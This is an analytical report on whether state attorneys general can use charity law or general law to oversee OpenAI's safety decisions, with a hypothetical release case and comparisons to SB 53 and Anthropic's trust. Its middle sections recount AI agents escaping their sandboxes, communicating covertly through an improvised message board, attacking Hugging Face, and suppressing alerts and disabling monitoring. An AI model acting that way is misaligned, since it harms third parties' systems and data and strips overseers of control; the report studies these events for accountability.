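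Some of the report card's other charges are weaker. It faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission, a change to the mission statement that Gioino (2026) had described in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. But the memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain knew of no change to the mission since the restructuring. According to the report card's summary, OpenAI has also dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the report card's details spread the four over roughly two years, so some must have been dissolved earlier.

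Before the settlement, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, LAist reported. The coalition based its proposal on Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An independent foundation would have had fewer conflicts of interest. But unless it also received the power to appoint directors and halt releases, it would have had no more say over OpenAI's next model than any other charity.

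### The missing report and OpenAI's answers

The company was supposed to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The campaigners had asked OpenAI to explain in it which decisions count as "safety and security", when the committee had delayed a model, and what the committee had known before the attack on Hugging Face. A missing report is one of the few breaches an outsider can establish without internal documents. Bonta could ask a court to order its publication, though the memorandum specifies only that the report must cover progress toward the mission.

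OpenAI maintains that the structure works as intended. It wrote in its restructuring announcement that the Foundation controls the business, "keeping our mission at the center". It did not respond when CalMatters, which wrote LAist's article, asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August 2026 it promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow down training its models in the meantime.

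That framework, from April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous category, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. By September 2026 OpenAI had put its new model, Astra, in that category for hacking, and Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra. The settlement gave neither attorney general a right to advance notice of the release, although Bonta and Jennings probably had this kind of release in mind when they insisted on the committee's power.

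### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Kolter and Taylor testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, not the attorneys general. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, had asked Bonta for relator status, which lets a private person sue on the state's behalf over a charity. Bonta refused, and Musk pursued the case in his own name. OpenAI told the court about the refusal in April 2025, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

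After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely and suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he would appeal and stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

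Molo is right about that, so the outcome does little to limit the attorneys general. The jury's decision about when Musk should have sued does not settle how long a state has to sue. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even if Musk had won, it would have been unclear how the result applied to product safety, because he objected to OpenAI's turn to profit, not to the release of a particular model.

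The public learned more from the trial than from the meetings that the settlement requires between OpenAI and the attorneys general. Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions about the committee in open court, but nothing is public about what OpenAI says in the meetings.

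## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the laws the states used

Nine months after OpenAI restructured, AI models it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California and Delaware could treat the attack as a failure of OpenAI's charity and enforce the commitments they had obtained in October 2025, or they could use laws that apply to any business. California sued under these general laws, as states with no supervisory role over the charity had already done. Delaware has opened an investigation, but it is unclear which of its powers it is using.

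### Two months of warnings

The attackers were AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet. Not For Private Gain has put together a timeline, drawing on details that OpenAI released:

- On May 12, agents in separate sandboxes began communicating through an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
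- On June 27, employees looking into suspicious activity traced it to the hacking tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents soon found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet.

About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 actions. They ran programs on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. The software that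 OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running during the tests, and the company took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

On July 21, OpenAI announced its part in the attack. On August 18 it promised to slow its model training while it improved its safeguards. In a report on August 26 it acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and described plans for more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It restarted its largest training run two days later.

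The advice of June 27 is the most damaging of these facts, because it shows that OpenAI's staff had linked the strange behavior to the tests before the attack and let the tests continue. It is less clear who made that decision or why. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The staff may have honestly misjudged the danger, or they may have been rushing to finish the model. The difference matters to a charity regulator because the October settlement limits what directors may consider but does not forbid honest mistakes.

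### Fifteen attorneys general and Alabama

In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, does not list California's Rob Bonta or Delaware's Kathleen Jennings among the signatories. The 15 told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

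The demand to stop testing is as intrusive as anything at step 6, but it falls outside the scale because the 15 states could have sent the same letter to a company with ordinary shareholders. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, signed the letter. His office has dealt with the Hershey trust for more than two decades and is not known to have used its power over the trust to question how Hershey makes chocolate, but it used general law to tell a company on the other side of the country to halt its experiments.

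The letter did not bind OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents. He announced it on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office) rests on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Marshall made 16 detailed requests about OpenAI's operations, including requests for the names of everyone involved in the tests and of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing, a detailed description of the safety measures, and documents about any other occasion on which OpenAI's agents had broken into a computer system.

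None of the requests mentions OpenAI's charitable purpose or its settlement with California and Delaware, but Marshall defined "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation and its board members. One request covers any policy, procedure or oversight meant to keep tests safe, which could include the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee. A state with no authority over OpenAI's charity can therefore ask for much of the evidence that a charity regulator would need.

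### The two charity regulators investigate

Bonta opened an investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report. He added that he was watching whether AI companies complied with California's laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not list charity law, but this means little because he was talking about the whole industry, and most AI companies do not have a charity as their parent.

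On September 30 Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The California memorandum already entitled his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations and to quarterly meetings with its managers. He may have used a subpoena because he had not learned enough from these, or simply because it is a normal way to begin a consumer protection case.

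A public interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in a California state court in late September for failing to control the agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Jennings had also served a subpoena on OpenAI. The subpoena's legal basis matters more than that of any other state's investigation. If Jennings relied on her authority over charities, this would be the clearest known case of a foundation regulator investigating how a controlled company tests its products. If she relied on consumer protection law, it would resemble Alabama's investigation.

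It is not clear which she did. Her approval of the restructuring a year earlier does not show which, because Bonta accepted the same restructuring and then sued under general law. Even a subpoena based on charity powers would show only that she claims the right to ask about OpenAI's tests, and a court might still refuse to let her change them.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The same court hears disputes about the memorandum, so he could also have brought a claim there for breach of OpenAI's commitments.

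The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state could sue Tarn Chocolate under it if the company advertised that it tested every batch for lead but did not. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or many people share. The state could use it if waste from Tarn's factory poisoned a town's water. Neither case would depend on whether a foundation controlled Tarn.

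The first claim is mainly about deception. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much to this claim, since a statement can mislead the public without anyone intending it to.

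Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several other incidents from the complaint, involving RubyGems (a public collection of program code), the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. In some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

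If the two figures are right and count the same kind of incident, the gap between them is probably the strongest part of the deception claim. A judge could compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public, without deciding how much testing is safe. OpenAI could reply that it left out minor incidents, or that its public count used a narrower definition of losing control.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Bonta has to persuade the court that OpenAI's experiments threaten the public, not only the organizations whose systems the agents entered. He argues that a future incident could put at risk any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. He adds in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments.

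He relies partly on OpenAI's own research to show that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

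Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and to end the nuisance. He also asks for restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, and $5 billion if the court counted a million misled users the same way.

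For safety, the court orders would matter more than the money. A judge who ruled for California could tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its experimental models. The October settlement mostly determines who at OpenAI makes such decisions and what they may consider. California could therefore intervene more directly in OpenAI's operating decisions through general law than it has so far through charity supervision.

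OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta accuses it of stonewalling.

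Pusateri is partly right that the problem is common. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organizations' systems, after the companies accidentally left them outside a sandbox. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. Accidents at other companies are also no defense to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

### The Foundation as a defendant

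Bonta supervises the OpenAI Foundation, but the opening pages of his complaint against it do not support reading the suit as charity supervision. In them, he treats the Foundation and the company as a single "OpenAI", does not mention the memorandum or the charitable purpose, and writes that AI developers are responsible for acting safely "like any business". The two laws named on the cover do not completely rule out an argument from charity law. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, covers "unlawful" practices, so a state can use it against a company that has broken some other law.

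Florida, which has no supervisory role over the Foundation, had already sued it in June 2026, along with OpenAI Group and Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's effects on users. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. When it announced the suit, the office alleged that OpenAI had put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the state also accused OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The legal theories are almost the same as California's, although Florida's allegations concern a product already on sale and California's concern experiments on unreleased models.

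| 2026 | Action | Does the state supervise OpenAI's charity? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida's suit over ChatGPT | No | Deceptive trade practices; public nuisance |
| August | Letter from 15 attorneys general | No | Laws including consumer protection and data privacy |
| August | Alabama's subpoena | No | Deceptive trade practices |
| September | California's subpoena | Yes | Unclear, though Bonta had spoken of several general laws |
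| November (reported) | Delaware's subpoena | Yes | Unclear |
| November | California's suit | Yes | Unfair competition; public nuisance |

The Foundation may argue that it should not be a defendant because the company ran the tests. Rockwool used a similar argument about its Russian subsidiaries. Bonta's best reply would probably be that the Foundation is hardly a passive shareholder, because its Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the company's safety decisions. The October settlement would then help prove that the Foundation shared control of the tests, although the claim would still rest on general law.

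A victory over the Foundation would also be awkward for Bonta, because any penalty would come out of assets dedicated to its charitable purpose, which he is responsible for protecting. He could avoid this problem by collecting the money from the company.

### Why California may have relied on general law

If Bonta avoided charity law because he doubted that it covered OpenAI's tests, his choice supports the view that regulators supervise only the foundation's own affairs. But he could also have believed that charity law covered the tests and still preferred general law for practical reasons. The practical differences between the two routes are fairly clear, but which of them influenced him has to be inferred.

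The most plausible reason is that a deception case is easier to prove. In a charity case, Bonta would probably need internal evidence of what OpenAI's directors had considered, and the business judgment rule might still protect them. According to his complaint, OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But he could already begin a deception case by comparing OpenAI's public assurances with what its agents did.

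This explanation has a weakness, because the poor response he describes might have breached the memorandum's terms on information. Such a breach would have been simpler to prove than a public nuisance, but the claim would have been much narrower. Winning it might have produced documents but would not have made any test safer.

General law also offers stronger remedies than the memorandum, which sets no penalty for a broken promise. The company that ran the tests is not a party to the memorandum, but Bonta can sue it directly under the Unfair Competition Law and ask for penalties and profits. Nothing shows how much weight he gave these advantages.

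A more speculative explanation is that Bonta was reluctant to reopen his own settlement. Before the attack, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had urged him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI", according to Economic Security Project. If he had accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement a year after signing it, critics could have said he should never have accepted it. But he could have won credit by showing that the agreement had some force. He had reserved his right to bring other lawsuits, so he did not have to choose between the settlement and the consumer case.

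Bonta may also have wanted a ruling that would apply to other developers. If a court held that careless testing of AI agents was a public nuisance, California could use the precedent against Meta or Google. A ruling on the duties of OpenAI's charity would help little against them. Bonta's remarks in September about the wider industry fit this explanation. The state's newer law on advanced AI may have been less help because, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

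The consumer case could still lead to a charity case. If the consumer case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's directors under oath, as Musk's lawyers did. Bonta's lawyers could ask the committee's members whether anyone told them about the suspicious activity in June, and what they did about it.

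## Whether a charity regulator could judge and remedy an unsafe release

No court has decided whether a charity regulator can hold back a product, so the question is easiest to judge with an invented case. Alder AI is about to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. On March 1 its safety staff report that the model broke into a copy of a water utility's control system in 6 of 40 trials. They ask for four more weeks to test the safeguards, but the managers want to release the model on March 15. The Alder Foundation, whose purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits the public, appoints the company's directors and can stop a release. On March 8 the foundation's board hears from both the staff and the managers, then allows the release.

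To stop the release, a regulator would have to learn of the decision, show that the board had breached a duty, and get an order, all within a week.

### Hearing about it in time

Regulators sometimes learn of a charity's plans from the news. Press reports prompted Delaware's first letter to OpenAI about its restructuring, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Delaware had time to act because OpenAI did not complete the restructuring for another year. Journalists might not hear about the Alder staff's warning until after the release, if at all.

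Delaware also gets little routine information from charities. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no state rule on registering charities and none requiring notice of asset sales. An agreement like the California memorandum would help only partly, because the memorandum does not require notice of a release and Alder's next quarterly meeting might not be until April.

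In any of these places, the regulator's best chance is that an employee sends it the staff's report. The Danish Business Authority could then demand more documents from the foundation, and an American attorney general could issue a subpoena. But Alder could probably release the model before it had to respond to either demand.

### If Alder were Danish or German

In Denmark or Germany, where regulators review only legality, the outcome would depend mostly on the foundation's charter. If the charter required the foundation only to support the company and pay for research, the regulator could intervene only if the release might ruin the foundation.

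If the charter instead required the board to stop any release until the safety staff had finished their tests, the staff's written request for four more weeks would be enough to show the breach. The regulator could then order the board to stop the release.

Even then, a week might not be long enough. In Germany, a foundation that challenges an official order can normally disregard it until a court decides, unless the authority has declared the order immediately enforceable. Officials who usually review accounts and charter changes might hesitate to make that declaration over a product worth billions.

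An American court would probably enforce such a clear clause too. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case, a family foundation's charter required at least three members, who elect its directors. Fred Kirby, who ran the foundation, had been the only member for eleven years. The court thought a timely lawsuit would have forced him to appoint others. But he had appointed his wife and four children before anyone sued, and the court let the appointments stand.

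### Care, loyalty and oversight

If the Alder Foundation were a Delaware corporation with a purpose as general as OpenAI's, the regulator would have to rely on directors' general duties. A California regulator would probably have to use the same Delaware duties, as it would under the memorandum with OpenAI.

How closely a judge examines a decision depends on the circumstances. Independent Sector (2016) lists three standards that Delaware courts apply when someone asks them to block a corporate transaction:

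- Under the business judgment rule, the judge defers to the directors.
- Under enhanced scrutiny, which courts use mainly in takeovers, the judge asks whether the directors acted reasonably.
- Under entire fairness, the directors must prove that the transaction was fair.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The business judgment rule applies, so the regulator has to show gross negligence. Alder's board read the staff's report and questioned the staff who wrote it, so the board would almost certainly win, even if most experts thought its decision foolish. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote in *Oberly* that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of valid decisions by charity directors, just as they cannot for business directors. The regulator would have a real case if the board had approved the release in a ten-minute call without opening the report.

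The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the foundation's interests ahead of their own. If most of the board had a personal stake in the release, a judge would probably apply the entire fairness standard. *Oberly* shows that directors can meet even this standard. In 1985 the Kirby foundation exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred Kirby chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany shares, and the foundation had not asked an investment bank whether the exchange was fair. Delaware's attorney general challenged the exchange, but the court upheld it as fair. The two sides had used market prices, which gave the judges a benchmark for the terms. A model release has no market price, so a judge would have to look mainly at how the board decided.

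The regulator would first have to prove the conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten people on the OpenAI Foundation's board in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Sierra might benefit from an early release, but so would thousands of other customers, and a judge would probably want evidence of a more specific gain.

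The overlap between the two boards gives the regulator a better argument, because Delaware courts treat directors who serve two organizations with opposing interests as conflicted. But OpenAI can point out that its company's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, so both boards formally have the same goal.

Delaware's courts treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors breach the duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process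 for hearing about it.

*Marchand* would help a regulator if Alder's staff had no way to reach the foundation's board. It would also make the part-time Safety and Security Committee's apparent lack of its own staff more serious for OpenAI. But Alder's board had a reporting system and listened to the warning, so the regulator would have to show that the directors let the release go ahead in bad faith, which is very difficult. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to business risks that break no law. *Marchand* concerned a company's own board, not a foundation that controls a company.

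The regulator might instead challenge the foundation for re-electing the company's directors after the release. *Oberly* makes such a challenge difficult. The attorney general had objected that Fred Kirby voted the foundation's shares to put himself on companies' boards. The court knew of no rule that would stop a charity from voting its shares as its directors choose, unless the vote threatened or harmed the charity's interests. For a foundation with a purpose like Alder's, though, those interests arguably include the safety of the company's models.

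### What the directors weighed

The regulator would have a stronger case if Alder's directors, like OpenAI's, may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The judge could then look only at what the directors considered, instead of having to choose between experts who disagree about whether 6 break-ins in 40 trials is normal at this stage.

Suppose the minutes of March 8 read: "A competitor launches on March 20. Each week of delay costs about $40 million." That page alone might show a breach.

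The regulator could lose the same case if the minutes were written more carefully. A lawyer might record that the board considered only the mission, that two outside experts advised it, and that it expected the model to help utilities find flaws before attackers did, and leave out the competitor and the $40 million. The directors would deserve to win if they had really reasoned this way. Otherwise, the regulator would need other evidence, such as a message from the chief executive warning of a lost contract, or proof that the sales staff had promised customers in January that they would have the model on March 15.

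Directors would not necessarily lose the case because of false minutes. In *Oberly*, the plaintiffs accused Fred Kirby of falsifying minutes. The court said falsification could breach a director's duty of candor, but it took no action because nobody had been misled or harmed. A regulator who had relied on false minutes would have a stronger complaint.

A mission-only rule is therefore most useful against directors who are careless or frank. Directors may also respond to it by no longer writing about money, which would make later cases harder. But some would find it awkward to sign minutes that left out a discussion of revenue they had heard, and they might argue for delaying the release.

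### Which orders could stop the release

Only an injunction is likely to stop the release in time. A Delaware judge can grant a preliminary injunction if the regulator will probably win the full case, waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that harm outweighs the harm the injunction would cause the other side. In the Hershey case, Attorney General Fisher got his injunction 12 days after asking for it. Alder's regulator would have at most seven days, although courts can issue a temporary restraining order faster.

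Judge Morgan stopped the Hershey trustees' sale partly because nobody could undo it once it was complete. Alder would reply that if something goes wrong, it can switch off a model that customers use on Alder's own servers, though an attack on a water system could do its damage first. If Alder plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the case for a delay would be much stronger because nobody could recall the copies.

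If the minutes showed that the board had weighed revenue, the judge could order the board to decide again on proper grounds and hold back the release in the meantime, without banning the model. This might give the staff much of their four weeks. Delaware's attorney general sought something similar in *Oberly* when he asked the court to appoint independent directors to reconsider the share exchange. The Delaware Supreme Court found this hard to reconcile with his claim that the exchange was unfair. But the foundation had already completed the exchange, and reconsideration makes more sense before a release than after one.

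Removing directors would usually take too long, and it would be hard to justify before the release had hurt anyone. In *Oberly*, Fred Kirby had hidden his family's appointment from the other directors for two years, but the judges refused to remove him because there was no proof that the foundation had lost money or that he had profited.

With more time, a state can change who runs a charity. The leadership of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owned the defense contractor Hughes Aircraft, was disputed after Hughes died in 1976. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Delaware's attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate asked the state's Court of Chancery to decide who should control the institute. The court appointed new trustees in 1984. This dispute belongs at step 4 of the scale at most, because it was about who would run the charity, not what Hughes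 Aircraft built.

Damages cannot stop a release, and they are poorly suited to this kind of harm because, in a charity case, the directors would pay the foundation for its own losses. If the model helped criminals shut down a town's water supply but earned Alder a large profit, the foundation might have no loss to recover, and the residents would have to sue for themselves. Delaware also allows a corporation's charter to protect directors from damages for breaching their duty of care.

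An agreement like OpenAI's would not help the regulator much here, because the foundation's board approved the release and the regulator would have to prove improper motives. The agreement would help more if it also barred any release until the safety staff had completed specified tests. The regulator could check that condition as easily as a hospital's bed count.

### Lawyers, auditors and outside experts

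Few charity regulators have the staff for a lawsuit like this. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) has the best national figures, from a survey in 2013 and 2014. The survey counted about 355 people, including support staff, overseeing charities in 48 states and other jurisdictions.

| Full-time posts for charity oversight | Share of jurisdictions |
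|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 19% |

The survey is more than ten years old, but the shortage has probably not eased. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), a group of charity officials, write in *Charitable Oversight* that the states' resources have mostly stayed the same while the number of charities has grown. More than 300,000 new charitable organizations obtained tax exemptions from 2020 through 2023.

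Most of charity regulators' work has nothing to do with controlled companies. In the survey, 62% of offices named fundraising abuses as a common subject of enforcement, compared with 36% for governance. One case Atkins and colleagues describe is the theft of more than $9,000 from a school volleyball club in Ohio. In a Delaware case decided in April 2026, the state's attorney general agreed that a small foundation's only director had been validly elected but disputed the date (Delaware Courts, 2026).

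A state can expand its team for an important case, as Delaware did when it hired outside lawyers and bankers for its talks with OpenAI. But a spokesman for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes in a corporation's charter. California's Charitable Trusts Section has a legal and audit unit, according to a presentation published by the California State Senate. These lawyers, bankers and auditors could value a company or find a hidden loan, but they could not judge whether 6 break-ins in 40 trials was alarming.

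Regulators could hire people who can judge whether a release is unsafe. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. Five weeks is quick for an investigation but too slow for Alder. Another advantage of a mission-only rule is that lawyers and auditors already know how to search minutes and emails for a motive.

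### SB 53, consumer law and nuisance

State attorneys general can also act against AI companies that no charity controls. In California, the main alternatives differ in what the state must prove and what a court can order:

| Law | What the state must prove | Would the judge have to decide how safe the model is? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company broke its own published safety framework | Usually not | Fines |
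| Consumer law | The company misled the public, or acted unlawfully or unfairly | Not in a deception case | Penalties and court orders |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct interferes with rights the public shares | Yes | Court orders |

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Alder had committed in its framework not to release a model capable of attacking water systems unless a certain safeguard was in place, the attorney general would only need to check whether it was. If the framework didn't cover such attacks, the staff's warning would not matter under this part of the law.

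OpenAI's framework shows how this could work. In May 2026 the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had then released two versions of GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied. It did assess the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

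The accusation is easy to check by seeing whether the published documents include the tiers. But the fines are tiny for a company of this size. If a court counted four missing tiers in each of three releases as separate violations, OpenAI would owe at most $12 million, about 0.01% of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

A more serious weakness is that companies write their own rules. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework OpenAI published for SB 53 is weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. An ambitious framework gives a company more ways to break the law, so companies have a reason to promise little.

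Consumer law works similarly if the company has made public promises. If Alder's website said that it never releases a model over its safety staff's objections, the state could argue that the statement would become false on March 15, and ask for an order before then. California might also be able to use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition case, which would let it ask a court for more than a fine. If Alder had promised nothing, the state would probably have to rely on unfairness or nuisance, and the judge would again have to decide how dangerous the model was. California's suit against OpenAI combines deception with nuisance, but the state filed it after an attack.

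For most releases, these laws are more practical than charity law. Charity law has an advantage when a company has made few promises and its directors have chosen revenue over a mission they were bound to follow.

### Anthropic's trust has no charity regulator

If Alder were organized like Anthropic, the charity-law route would probably not exist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees generally choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the trust is not a charity.

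*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a goal instead of for particular people. Delaware allows such trusts even if the goal is not charitable. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a person named in the trust's terms can enforce it, and a court can fill the role if nobody is available. Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no role for a public authority, and there is no sign that any charity regulator supervises the trust. The agreement is not public, and the trust does not have to file it anywhere, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops.

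Jennings could try to argue that a trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is charitable in substance. But the trustees must also support the company's pursuit of profit, and their special shares carry no economic rights, so there would be almost no charitable money for her to protect.

If the trustees let Anthropic release a model that its safety staff opposed, only the company, which wanted the release, and stockholders who might profit from it would have a clear right to complain. Minutes that mentioned a competitor's launch would not prove a breach, because Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit.

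A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A state that wanted to stop an unsafe release at Anthropic would therefore have to use SB 53, consumer law or nuisance, as it would with a developer that had only ordinary shareholders.
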